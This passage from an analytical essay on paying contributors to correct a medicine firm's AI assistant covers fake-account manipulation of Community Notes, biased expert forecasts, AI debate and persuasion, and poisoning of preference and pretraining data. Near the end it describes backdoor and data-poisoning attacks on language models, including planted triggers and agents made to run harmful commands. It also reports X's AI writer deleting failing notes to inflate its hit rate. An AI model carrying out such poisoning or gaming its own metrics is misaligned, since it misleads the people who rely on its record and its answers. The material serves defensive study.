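The attack depends on choosing which note to rate. Anyone eligible can rate any note on X, so ten fake accounts can all rate the same one. X also asks contributors for ratings, by sending them notifications or listing notes in a feed called "Needs Your Help". Selvam and colleagues describe a check X has deployed that recalculates a note's score using only the ratings X requested. If this score differs too much from the original, X doesn't show the note.

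If X asked a random 1% of eligible raters about each note, each fake account would have a 1% chance of being asked about the note the attacker cares about. The attacker would need 1,000 accounts to get ten into the sample on average, which would raise the cost from $30.50 to about $3,000. For a 95% chance of getting at least ten, the attacker would need about 1,570 accounts.

The 1% is an illustration, and the people who answer X's notifications aren't a random sample. They choose whether to answer, and attackers are presumably keener than most to answer a notification about their target. If honest people answered a tenth of the time and fake accounts always did, the ratio of fake accounts to honest people would be ten times as high among the answers as among the people X asked. The medicine firm could reduce this problem by paying the people it selects to answer, so that most of them do.

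Random selection works like the random pairing that protects agreement payments from a ring of friends. Stricter identity checks also make manipulation harder, but they keep out some honest people. Selvam and colleagues point out that raising the score threshold would delay good notes. With random selection, anyone can still rate anything, as long as the operator compares their ratings with those from the sample.

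### Voting good notes down

As Selvam and colleagues describe it, the check on solicited ratings can keep a bad note off display when attackers have voted it up, but it doesn't restore a good note that attackers have voted down. Selvam and colleagues calculate that a handful of ratings can be enough to bring down many of the notes on display.

Truong and colleagues studied larger campaigns. They ran X's public algorithm on a simulation in which 10,750 people rated 20,000 notes, with a mix of ratings that matched the real data. Some of these people dishonestly voted down helpful notes from one side. When they made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm suppressed every helpful note they targeted, while notes from the other side came through as before. If honest raters were polarised or preferred to rate notes from a particular side, as few as 5% dishonest raters could be enough to suppress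 nine in ten of the targeted notes.

To filter out bad raters, the algorithm ignores people whose ratings match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. This catches dishonest raters while they are rare, but once there are enough of them to change the outcomes, their ratings start to match those outcomes. In a version where dishonest raters attacked helpful notes from both sides, the filter failed when they reached about 12% of the crowd.

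These results probably overstate the danger for X, whose full system has more defences than the simulation. Even without attackers or polarised raters, the simulated algorithm failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes. An attack on X would also take far more accounts. About 1.15 million people had rated notes by June 2025, and 20% of that is roughly 230,000 accounts, costing about $690,000 a month in phone plans. Most of those people aren't active at any one time, so an attacker would need fewer accounts than that. But if the medicine firm relied on 50 volunteers, an attacker would need only about ten accounts, costing $30 a month.

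A campaign like this should be visible. In the simulation, the share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to 1%. If corrections about one company's products suddenly stopped being accepted, the operator would have good reason to ask an expert to review them.

People organise to vote notes down. CJR describes how Shadow of Ezra, a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers, posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A note correcting the claim appeared after about three hours. The channel then asked its subscribers to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. CJR found at least twenty similar appeals from this channel and one other.

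It's hard to tell how much difference the appeal made, because notes often disappear anyway. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, and notes about politics and health were among those most likely to do so. Some notes must have disappeared because later raters noticed problems that earlier ones missed. An operator that pays for each published correction should therefore wait before paying, or it will buy many corrections that don't last.

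### What a note is worth

X gives authors a financial reason to want notes on their posts removed. In October 2023 Elon Musk announced that posts corrected by Community Notes would no longer earn a share of the platform's revenue, to encourage "accuracy over sensationalism" (Fortune, 2023). Posts with a helpful Community Note also earn nothing under X's *Original Content Rewards Program*, which replaced the revenue-sharing programme in September 2026.

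How much an author loses depends on how far the post spreads. Roytburg (2026), in *One of X’s most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned*, interviewed a man who typically made $3,000 to $10,000 a month from X under the old programme. After one of his posts got more than 50 million views, his next fortnightly payment was "in the thousands".

If that payment was $5,000 and all of it came from that post, X paid about 10 cents per thousand views. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) estimates that a note reduces a post's views by about 160,000 over the next 48 hours, or 5.5% of its total. Without a note, the average post that received one would have had about 2.9 million views and earned about $290 at that rate. The lost views account for only $16 of that, so nearly all of the lost income comes from X's rule.

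This is a rough estimate from one person's income, and the new programme counts views differently. Many authors aren't in the programme, so they lose nothing. But $290 is several times what ten fake accounts cost, and an author who posts misleading things every week could reuse them. For a post with 50 million views, even $3,000 could be worth paying.

The rule also lets people hurt a rival by getting a note attached to the rival's posts. Musk answered that anyone abusing the system would be "immediately obvious" because X's code and data are public. Selvam and colleagues' results suggest that this is too optimistic for a small, one-off attack, although public data makes repeated attacks easier to spot.

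For the platform, a note is worth roughly what it would cost to get the same correction elsewhere. Purnell (2026) estimates in *AI Writers on Community Notes* that AI-written notes may have saved between $577,000 and $3.4 million in professional fact-checking over seven months. X displayed about 5,700 of them in that time, so if they account for all of the saving, each one replaced between $100 and $600 worth of work. Weibo pays at most about $7 for an approved note, which is far less than the note is worth if its quality is anywhere near as good.

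Purnell found that it took 908 volunteer ratings to produce one displayed human-written note, because most notes fail or stay undecided. At 5 cents for a ten-second rating, paying the raters would cost about $45 per displayed note. Ten seconds isn't long enough to read a source, so a medicine firm that wanted its raters to check the evidence would have to pay them far more.

### Rewarding writers without paying them

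X rewards good note writers with access instead of money. Human writers who do well enough become "top writers", who can see users' requests for notes and whose notes get priority when X asks people to rate notes. Only 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 qualified.

For AI writers, which X has allowed since September 2025, Miller and colleagues describe a stricter version. An AI writer's daily limit depends on its hit rate:

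hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated not helpful) / all notes submitted.

The hit rate covers the last 14 days and leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, while one with 20% can submit 500, the maximum. Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% therefore lets a writer get about twenty times as many notes shown.

Subtracting the failures helps separate honest contributors from people who invent errors. In the medicine firm's scheme, reviewers accept 90% of honest corrections and 20% of invented ones. If they reject all the others, honest contributors have a hit rate of 80% and people who invent errors have a hit rate of −60%. A firm that tied its daily limits to this score could quickly cut off the person sending thirty invented corrections an hour, without asking anyone for a deposit.

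Such a person would then open a new account, so the limit for newcomers has to be low. X makes new AI writers submit 50 practice notes before they can publish. Automatic checks test whether the links work, whether the notes are abusive, and whether they address the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that had started the process, 32 published notes. Only five of the rest failed the check on claims and opinion, and most of the others gave up or never used the access they had earned.

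Writers can improve their hit rate by deleting notes that are doing badly. A deleted note still counts as a submission, but it can no longer be subtracted as a failure. If a writer submits 100 notes, of which 15 succeed and five are heading for rejection, deleting those five in time raises the hit rate from 10% to 15%. X's own AI writer uses a program that checks new ratings every minute and does this. Deleting hopeless notes spares volunteers from having to finish judging them, but it also makes the record of rejected notes understate how often a writer is wrong.

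These rewards have produced many notes. Purnell found that X displayed 18% of AI-written notes between September 2025 and March 2026, compared with 8.9% of human-written ones. Indicator reported that eight AI contributors wrote half of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. In June, X's own AI writer produced 52% of the notes X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings.

That writer learns from notes that people rated as helpful. Like a model trained on thumbs-up ratings, it could learn to write notes that look convincing whether or not they are right. Human raters are the main protection against this, and fewer people may now be writing competing notes. On 42% of the posts with a displayed note, only AI had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI's note and were satisfied with it. People may also have been too busy to write one, or have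 stopped looking for posts to correct because AI usually proposes a note first.

*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) used the score threshold for publication as a natural experiment to test whether having a note published leads human writers to write more. It found no clear positive effect. An operator that hopes to replace payment with recognition shouldn't assume that publication alone will keep people writing.

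### What people have sold on Wikipedia

Some businesses pay for favourable Wikipedia articles. In 2013, volunteer editors uncovered a network of accounts belonging to Wiki-PR, a firm that sold Wikipedia editing to companies, and blocked more than 250 of the accounts. In June 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, changed its terms of use to require paid editors to disclose their employer and client.

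People willing to use fake accounts are also willing to ignore a disclosure rule. In August 2015 the Foundation announced that editors had blocked another 381 accounts, in a case known as Orangemoody. The group behind them approached businesses and artists whose draft articles Wikipedia's reviewers had rejected. Its members posed as experienced editors, offered to get the articles published for a fee, and in some cases later demanded monthly payments to protect them. Editors deleted 210 articles the group created. The disclosure rule is still useful because it lets editors block an undisclosed paid account without proving that its text is biased.

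The victims were easy to find because Wikipedia's rejected drafts are public. If the medicine firm publishes the corrections it rejects, as curl does with its reports, it should leave out the contributors' names and contact details. Otherwise someone could write to the contributors and offer to get a correction accepted for $50.

Wikipedia also limits what newcomers can do, which gives people a reason to inflate their records. Editing articles on some of the most disputed subjects requires an account that is at least 30 days old and has made 500 edits. Some people reach 500 by making trivial changes, such as adding a link or moving a comma. At one a minute, that takes a little over eight hours. Administrators can withdraw the access, but only if somebody looks through the edits and notices. X's hit rate is harder to inflate because it depends on what other people think of the work.

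Prizes for quantity cause similar trouble. Wikipedia Pages Wanting Photos, an annual contest, rewards people for adding pictures to as many articles as possible. In 2021, editors complained that some entrants were adding unsuitable pictures in bulk. Each bad picture took seconds to add, and another volunteer then had to find and remove it.

### Who chooses the judges

On Wikipedia and in the ordinary ratings on X, people choose what they judge. This attracts people who know or care about a subject, but also those with money at stake. Weibo's own reviewers decide which corrections stand, which makes fake raters useless but leaves contributors dependent on the company's judgment.

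The medicine firm could instead choose judges at random from a pool of pharmacists whose identities it has checked. Suppose the pool has 1,000 accounts and a supplement seller secretly controls 50 of them. If anyone can vote, all 50 can support the seller's correction, and on a quiet day they may be the only accounts that vote. If the firm picks 15 judges at random and follows the majority, the panel will include fewer than one of the seller's accounts on average. The chance that it includes at least eight, enough for a majority, is less than one in a million. If the seller controlled 300 accounts, that chance would be about 5%, so the firm still has to check identities.

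Fifteen pharmacists at $3 each would cost $45, slightly more than the $40 for one expert. The panel is a waste of money for a question whose answer one expert can look up. It makes more sense when experts disagree, or when contributors have reason to suspect the firm of favouring its own products. In those cases the firm's staff shouldn't pick the panel. They could commit in advance to a random draw and let an outsider verify it.

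Publishing the votes afterwards would let outsiders look for bias, but it would also help attackers. X releases its ratings after 48 hours, and Selvam and colleagues used them to find the weakness and help fix it. An attacker could use the same data to learn how to place fake accounts on opposite sides. A firm with a randomly drawn panel risks less by publishing, because knowing how past judges voted doesn't help anyone get onto the next panel.

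## Contributors who profit from a particular answer, and judges who can be persuaded

Drawing judges at random keeps a supplement seller's fake accounts off the panel, but the seller can still submit a misleading correction and try to persuade an honest panel to accept it. Someone who would gain $50,000 from a recommendation has little interest in a $100 reward. The medicine firm could pay such people more for being accurate, pay someone else to argue against them, or limit how much they can change.

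### How an outside stake inflates a report

Suppose a trial due next year will show whether a supplement relieves joint pain. In the meantime, the firm asks a physiotherapist how likely the supplement is to work, and has its assistant recommend it in that share of relevant conversations. After the trial, the firm pays the physiotherapist using a proper scoring rule:

payment = k × (1 − (outcome − report)²).

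The outcome is 1 if the supplement works and 0 if it doesn't, and k is the most the firm can pay. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports r earns k(r − p)² less on average than by reporting p, so a physiotherapist with no outside stake does best by being honest.

Now suppose the physiotherapist also sells the supplement, and would earn v dollars more if the assistant always recommended it than if it never did. A report of r then brings in v × r from sales, and the physiotherapist will choose the r that maximises

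v × r − k(r − p)².

The most profitable report is p + v/(2k). If v is $50 and k is $100, a physiotherapist who believes the probability is 40% will report 65%, which is 25 percentage points too high. The exaggeration lowers the physiotherapist's expected payment by $6.25 but adds $12.50 in sales.

A larger payment shrinks the exaggeration but never removes it, because the penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration and a small exaggeration therefore costs almost nothing. When k is $100, exaggerating by one percentage point costs a cent on average and earns 50 cents. To hold the exaggeration to one point, the firm needs a k of $2,500, which is 50 times the outside stake.

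For the seller with $50,000 at stake, the same limit requires a k of $2.5 million. A seller who believed the probability was 40% and said so would receive $1.9 million on average for a single forecast. The firm could charge an entry fee of $1.9 million, but few honest people would agree to that, because they would lose $300,000 if the trial succeeded and win only $200,000 if it failed.

If the firm knew the size of the stake, it could subtract the expected exaggeration from the report. But people with something to sell have good reason to hide their stake.

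### Dividing the influence among many people

The firm could instead ask 20 people and average their reports, so that each person controls only a twentieth of the decision. If only one of the 20 is a seller, that person must exaggerate by 20 percentage points to move the average by one point. The firm can therefore offer much smaller payments for accuracy.

| Who has the $50,000 stake | k per contributor | Total for all contributors | How far the average moves |
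| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The only contributor | $2.5 million | $2.5 million | 1 point |
| One of 20 contributors | $6,250 | $125,000 | 1 point |
| A seller who controls all 20 accounts | $6,250 | $125,000 | 20 points |
| A seller who controls all 20 accounts | $125,000 | $2.5 million | 1 point |

With 100 contributors, a lone seller couldn't move the average by more than one point even if the firm paid nothing for accuracy.

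Collusion undoes this. If the seller runs the 20 accounts, or shares the profits with the people who do, every report rises by 20 points and so does the average. The firm then needs $2.5 million again. Twenty shops that each stood to gain $50,000 from the same supplement would do as much damage, even if they never spoke. Dividing the influence therefore works only if contributors are separate people with mostly separate interests.

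Wüthrich, York and Parkes, in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, prove that the same pattern holds much more generally. They consider an official who asks experts for the probability of an event, makes a decision based on the answers, and pays the experts once the outcome is known. They allow almost any payment rule and any way of turning reports into a decision, as long as experts without an outside stake do best by being honest. If the decision depends on the average report, the distortion in the worst case is at least roughly

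(total outside stakes / total budget) × (slope² / number of experts),

where the slope measures how strongly the decision responds to the average. Some constants and a slowly growing logarithm are left out. For a family of simple decisions, they also give a payment rule that comes close to this limit, by paying most for accuracy where a report affects the decision most. But no budget removes the distortion completely unless the official ignores the experts.

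Sudden jumps in the decision are especially easy to exploit. Wüthrich and colleagues show that if a small change in the reports can make the decision jump, the worst-case distortion is at least a sixteenth of the jump, however large the budget and however small the outside stake. The medicine firm shouldn't switch from warning against a supplement to recommending it as soon as the average report passes 50%. Making the wording gradually more favourable as the average rises would be safer.

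Their results on bribery are more encouraging. In one example, a city will spend between $30 million and $130 million on flood defences, depending on how likely experts think an extreme storm is. A construction company that earns 5% of this spending can bribe the experts. If the city consults one expert, it can guarantee honest reports with a payment budget of $100 million, which is far too much. With 100 experts, a total of $1 million is enough.

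The guarantee depends on how the company pays its bribes. In the model, the company promises experts a share of the whole investment, including the $30 million the city would spend anyway, so even a small bribe is expensive compared with what it achieves. If it offered them a share of only the extra spending, it would avoid most of that expense, and bribery could become profitable again.

The budget also has to be proportional to what the briber could gain. Wüthrich and colleagues simulated a lender that asks people how likely a borrower is to repay, using data from loans of about $80 to farmers in Uganda. Assuming that a briber could gain the full value of the loan, they found that the lender needed about 100,000 advisers before the advice was worth paying for. The researchers acknowledge that it would be hard to find that many, and that each adviser's share might be too small to motivate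 any effort.

### Ratings that nobody can score later

No future event will show which of two explanations was clearer, so an operator can't pay raters for accuracy by checking their judgments against outcomes. Raters can still have a stake in what the model learns from them. Kleine Buening and colleagues give a small example of how a rater in preference tuning can gain by lying.

Suppose one rater cares only about detail and another only about plain wording. Answer A scores 0.5 on each, while answer B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for plain wording. The operator adds up the preferences the raters report and trains the model to give answers like the one with the higher total. If both raters are honest, A wins with a total of 1 against 0.75 for B, and the first rater gets 0.5. If the first rater instead pretends to dislike plain wording as strongly as the second likes it, their reports on wording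 cancel out and only detail counts. The operator then chooses B, which gives the first rater 0.75 and the second nothing.

Their remedy is to take the median of the raters' preferences on each feature instead of adding them up. Suppose three raters assign a weight to whether an answer mentions a certain brand. Two assign 0 and the third, who works for the brand, assigns 3. The average is 1 and the median is 0. If the third rater exaggerates and assigns 30, the average rises to 10 but the median stays at 0.

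The operator can't observe these weights directly, so the method uses each rater's choices to estimate a range of plausible weights for that rater. It then picks the model that does best under the least favourable medians within those ranges. Estimation errors leave raters with a small incentive to lie. This incentive shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many comparisons.

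The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. Each rater's preferences must be a simple weighted sum of features the operator already knows. The comparisons must cover the kinds of answers the model might learn to give. Most importantly, the model must be able to change each feature without affecting the others. This last assumption lets the method avoid the result that, with k raters, a lie-proof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the possible benefit. The assumption often fails for written answers, because adding detail usually makes an answer longer and harder to read.

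The method also has drawbacks when everyone is honest. A median doesn't reflect how strongly a minority feels. If one rater in five badly needs warnings about pregnancy and the other four slightly prefer shorter answers, the median will favour leaving the warnings out. The method also needs more data from each rater as the number of raters grows. One of the two terms in its error bound is proportional to the number of raters divided by the square root of the number of comparisons per rater. If the number of raters doubles, keeping that term constant requires four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

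The guarantee covers only a rater acting alone. A brand that controlled two of the three accounts in the example would decide the median. The results are also theoretical, so they show what an operator could aim for rather than how well the method would work on a real assistant. For the medicine firm, the lesson is to limit each rater's weight on each feature and to keep brand names out of the answers that raters compare.

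### Prizes for changing someone's mind

An operator can also pay for arguments that change a judge's mind. The most ambitious attempt was a competition announced in September 2022 by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund connected to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund expected to spend hundreds of millions of dollars based on its beliefs about AI and wanted to find out quickly if those beliefs were wrong.

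It published its probabilities about AGI, which it defined roughly as AI that can do any human job for $25 an hour or less. It offered $500,000 to anyone whose analysis moved one of those probabilities past a threshold.

| Claim | The fund's probability | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If people develop AGI by 2070, loss of control over it will cause extinction or drastically limit humanity's future | 15% | 7% | 35% |
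| People will develop AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| People will develop AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

For either of the first two, the prize rose to $1.5 million if the probability fell below 3% or rose above 75%.

The fund couldn't wait decades to see who was right, so it paid for changes in its own opinion. It tried to reduce the risks of this. A panel of forecasters with good track records would review some entries and could recommend its own prizes, in case the fund was too stubborn to admit a mistake. The fund also offered $200,000 prizes for the best reference work on a question and for the best critique of its position, even if they moved no probability past a threshold. In a footnote, the fund conceded that the competition might encourage people to hold views different from its own, and thought this was hard to avoid.

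Commenting on the Future Fund announcement, Nuño Sempere pointed out that the thresholds reward people for presenting only one side. Suppose a researcher finds one argument that would move the fund's probability from 15% to 36%, and another that would bring it back to 15%. Publishing the first alone could earn $500,000, while publishing both would earn a much smaller prize or nothing. Sempere suggested paying in proportion to how far each piece of information moved the probabilities.

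Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that paying in proportion to the size of a change would overpay for small changes. Suppose a funder divides its money between two scenarios according to their probabilities. A one-point change in those probabilities moves 1% of the money and makes that money about 1% more useful. A ten-point change moves 10% of the money and makes it about 10% more useful, so it is worth roughly a hundred times as much. Sempere accepted that large changes could be more valuable, but thought rewarding information was still safer than rewarding changed minds.

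Sempere's proposal pays for the size of every change, so it rewards people for pushing a judge's opinion up and then down again, just as Ben and Carla could earn money by moving the assistant's loss back and forth. It works only if the judge is hard to persuade with bad arguments.

Other commenters objected to the choice of judges. Guy Raveh found it strange to offer such a large prize for changing one person's views, because the probabilities were those of Nick Beckstead, who ran the competition. David Thorstad asked for judges who were less worried about AI. Charlie Dougherty wanted a prize for better arguments that the fund was already right, to remove the pressure to disagree.

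The competition never showed whether these fears were justified. FTX filed for bankruptcy within weeks, the fund's team resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay the prizes.

Open Philanthropy, another large funder, had welcomed the competition and later ran its own. It attracted 135 entries and offered six fixed prizes of $25,000 to $50,000 (Schukraft, 2023, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Open Philanthropy still wanted ideas that might change its views, but entrants didn't have to move a probability past a threshold to win. The judges liked some entries because they argued clearly for conclusions the judges rejected.

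This removes the reward for exaggerating, but the results still depend heavily on the judges' taste. Schukraft acknowledges that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. It is also unclear whether the winning essays made anyone's beliefs more accurate. But when an operator can't check a claim, paying a fixed amount for a useful argument is safer than basing the payment on the argument's effect on the judge.

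The medicine firm can at least test whether its reviewers are too easily convinced. If reviewers respond correctly to evidence, their average belief across many claims should be the same after hearing the arguments as before. Suppose they initially give claims about supplements a 20% chance of being true, and accept a claim once they think it is at least 60% likely. They should then accept at most a third of such claims, because accepting more would push the average above 20%. If they accept half, either they are too easily convinced or more than 20% of the claims were true. An expert can find out which by checking a sample of the claims.

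### Letting an opponent answer

A reviewer who hears only from the seller may never learn about the large trial that found no effect. If someone else has a reason to look for that trial, the seller's argument becomes much harder to defend. AI researchers have studied this idea as a way for people to supervise models that know more than they do. In a debate, two advocates defend opposite answers before a judge. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, where the judge hears from a single adviser.

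*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges were right about 70.1% of controversial factual claims after a debate between AI models. GPT-4o was right 69.8% of the time when judging the same kind of debate. AI judges that took on human-like personas did better, with accuracy of up to 78.5%. Debate's advantage over consultancy depended on the judge and was 19 percentage points at most.

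Debate seems to help most when the advocates have evidence that the judge lacks. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier studies found that debate could beat consultancy when advocates could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The gains were smaller in mathematics, coding and logic, where a judge can fail to follow an argument even after seeing all the evidence.

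The same paper points out that some of these comparisons were unfair to consultancy because researchers made the adviser defend an assigned answer even when it was wrong. Advisers give better advice when they can choose which answer to defend. But a supplement seller will argue for the supplement whatever the evidence shows, so the adviser with an assigned answer is the more realistic comparison for an operator worried about outside stakes.

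*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) separates judges who started with sound beliefs from those who started with mistaken ones. In one set of tests with AI judges, debate hardly changed overall accuracy, but accuracy rose in one group and fell in the other.

| AI judges' starting beliefs | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
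| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 91% → 93% | 92% → 75% |
| Mistaken | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

Debate mainly protected judges who were already right. In consultancy, a single adviser talked many of those judges out of the correct answer but also corrected some who were wrong. If nine in ten of an operator's judges started with sound beliefs, these figures imply that debate would raise accuracy from about 84% to 85%, while consultancy would lower it to 70%.

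The results varied widely between models. In another comparison, accuracy among judges with mistaken beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but fell from 16.7% to 5.6% for GPT-5.2. Debate didn't significantly improve any of the open-source models. The much stronger models released since then may be better at changing their answers for good reasons. An operator should still test its own AI judge on questions it initially gets wrong, because the judge could do poorly on these and still have a good average score.

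### When false claims persuade as well as true ones

The case for debate assumes that truth gives an advocate some advantage. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, give reasons to doubt that this advantage is large. They ran four experiments with almost 19,000 conversations, most of them about British political issues. People rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again.

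The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses for persuading people. They moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points compared with a conversation about something unrelated. AI moved it 4.6 points further. Extra coaching, which let debaters see what the AI would have said in their place, didn't significantly improve their results.

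AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across all the groups of persuaders, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinion moved.

True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers didn't randomly decide which claims would be false, but it counts against any payment rule that relies on readers noticing errors.

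These experiments are closer to consultancy than to debate, since nobody argued the other side. The listeners were ordinary people discussing politics, not pharmacists with time to look things up. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That fading helps a voter who has months to reconsider, but not a reviewer who accepts a correction the same afternoon.

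An opponent can't fully solve this problem, because a false claim often takes seconds to make and much longer to refute. If each side gets the same space, the seller can make more claims than the opponent has room to answer. The medicine firm should therefore limit the number of claims in a correction, not just its length, and require a source for each. At $40 per claim, checking 37 claims would cost $1,480, more than any single correction is likely to be worth, but checking all the claims would cost only $120 if the firm allowed three.

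An AI reviewer can check far more claims for the same money, but contributors can write text meant to manipulate it, much as attackers hijack AI agents through the web pages those agents read. The operator should have the reviewer treat everything in a submission as evidence to check, never as instructions to follow. The operator should also mix persuasive but false corrections into the submissions to see how many the reviewer accepts, and have a person approve any change that could hurt someone. Using several different models as reviewers offers only limited protection, because text that sways one may sway the others.

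### Choosing a remedy

Scoring a claim against later events works well when the answer will be known soon and contributors' outside stakes are small. If one of 20 physiotherapists has a $50 stake in the joint-pain trial, a maximum payment of $6.25 each is enough to keep the average within one point of the truth. If all 20 have that stake, the maximum has to rise to $125 each. Those are reasonable prices for a forecast that affects thousands of answers, although the firm may have to pay more to make the research worth doing. The method is useless for claims that no trial or official decision will settle, and far too expensive to use with the seller who has $50,000 at stake.

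Paying an opponent makes sense when the missing evidence exists and a judge would recognise it. Suppose 30% of polished corrections are misleading, and an opponent who spends $30 worth of effort checking each correction finds the flaw in 80% of the misleading ones. The opponent then succeeds 24% of the time, so the reward for a confirmed flaw has to be at least $125 to cover the effort. Opponents also make manipulation less profitable for the seller. Suppose a $1,000 campaign breaks even without opponents if it raises the chance of a recommendation by two percentage points. If opponents defeat it 80% of the time, it breaks even only if it would raise that chance by ten points when unopposed.

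As with annotators who check an accurate AI, the opponents' reward has to rise as errors become rarer. If only 3% of corrections are misleading, the reward has to be at least $1,250, which will tempt opponents to invent flaws. The firm would then do better to pay opponents a flat fee and test them with planted flaws, as it does its annotators. It should also choose each opponent at random from people whose identities it has checked, because otherwise the seller could volunteer and lose on purpose.

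Some claims have no known date when they will be settled, and an opponent could not find evidence to test them. A seller might cite unpublished results or the experience of satisfied customers. For such claims, the firm should limit the contributor's influence. If no company could raise the chance of a recommendation by more than one percentage point, the seller would gain at most $500 and the $1,000 campaign would lose money. The limit has to apply to everyone acting for the company combined, not to each account.

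The firm can do this by treating such a submission as a tip. Its own expert then searches for evidence without relying on what the seller selected, and the assistant's answer changes only if that search supports the claim. The firm should also copy Wikipedia's disclosure rule for paid editors and reject corrections from anyone who hides a financial interest.

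## Keeping paid corrections from poisoning the model

A supplement seller who can't get a misleading correction past the medicine firm's expert could instead sign up as a paid rater or sell the firm training data. Nobody checks 2,000 ratings as claims about medicine, the way the expert checks a correction, so if the firm trains on them, they change the assistant without anyone having approved the change. If the firm pays for each rating, it also pays the seller for the harmful ones.

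### How a vote becomes a change in the model

Preference tuning usually trains a reward model on people's choices, but some methods skip that step and adjust the assistant directly. One common method, direct preference optimisation, scores each answer by how much training has changed its probability:

score = β × log(probability now / probability before training).

The operator chooses β, and a larger value keeps the model closer to where it started. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the answer a rater preferred and halved that of the one they rejected. The preferred answer then leads by 0.14 points, which means a 53% chance that a person would choose it under the usual formula for comparisons. Since the rater did choose it, training keeps pushing in the same direction, and every further rating that favours the same claim adds another push. As with a reward model,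 a push on one answer also shifts the answers to related questions.

Suppose the seller's employee, a qualified pharmacist, rates 2,000 pairs of answers at $3 each and uses 200 of them to favour the supplement. The firm pays $6,000, including $600 for the manipulated ratings. If it audits 1% of the ratings, it checks about 20 and finds three mistakes on average. A careful pharmacist would average one mistake, but about one in 13 would make at least three. Hidden test items are even less likely to catch the employee, who answers honestly unless a question concerns the supplement.

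The employee can do this only if 200 of the pairs are about the supplement. Raters have far fewer chances to manipulate the model when a firm writes the questions and assigns them at random than when it pays people to rate their own conversations.

### What a few hundred votes can do

Researchers tested how far one user could change a model through its feedback buttons. The attacker could only write prompts and vote answers up or down. The researchers tuned small open models, including some with 7 billion parameters, on a mix of the attacker's votes and ordinary feedback, then checked whether the models repeated the attacker's claims in conversations the attacker had no part in.

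| What the attacker promoted | Type of test | Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | How often the model sided with the attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A made-up animal | Multiple choice | 200 | 1,800 | 51% to 65%, up from 5% |
| A made-up animal, with a second tuning method | Multiple choice | 200 | 1,800 | About 11% |
| False financial news | Multiple choice | 100 | 10,000 | 73%, up from 34% |
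| Insecure computer code | Written answers | 200 | 1,800 | 60% |
| Made-up things | Written answers | 5,000 | 5,000 | 16% |

The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers think this is because the poisoned examples all train the model toward the same claim, while ordinary feedback mostly concerns other subjects and so doesn't counteract them.

The weaker results matter just as much to an operator. A multiple-choice test shows the model the false claim, whereas an assistant has to produce it unprompted. When the models wrote their own answers, they mostly reverted to their earlier knowledge, and even a training set that was half poisoned changed only 16% of answers about made-up things. With direct preference optimisation, the second method, the effect on written answers was only about 5%. The researchers also had no access to the safeguards of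 commercial systems.

Insecure code was the exception because the models could already write the insecure pattern, so the attacker only had to make them more likely to use it. Getting an assistant to recommend a supplement it already has information about may be closer to this than to inventing an animal.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found a similar pattern in much larger experiments. They trained 72 models from scratch, planting documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked on every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the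 largest models' training text.

Souly and colleagues saw the same thing in fine-tuning, the later training for which paid contributors usually supply data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route, but add that nobody has studied closely how practical this would be.

Writing gibberish is simple to learn, and the figure of 250 does not hold for every behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more complicated one, in which an AI agent would carry out a harmful command. It survived all the clean training that followed. But when they cut the poison to one two-hundredth of the original amount, which still left 2,500 documents, the share of prompts on which the attack worked at least once in 32 attempts fell from 20% to 1.4%.

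Results for ratings also conflict. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who adds new ratings may need many of them. In an earlier experiment, an attack meant to make a model obey any harmful request containing a secret phrase failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned. By contrast, *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that ten poisoned examples in about 1,000 were enough to bias a model's work on one narrow task, with average success rates between 16% and 67%.

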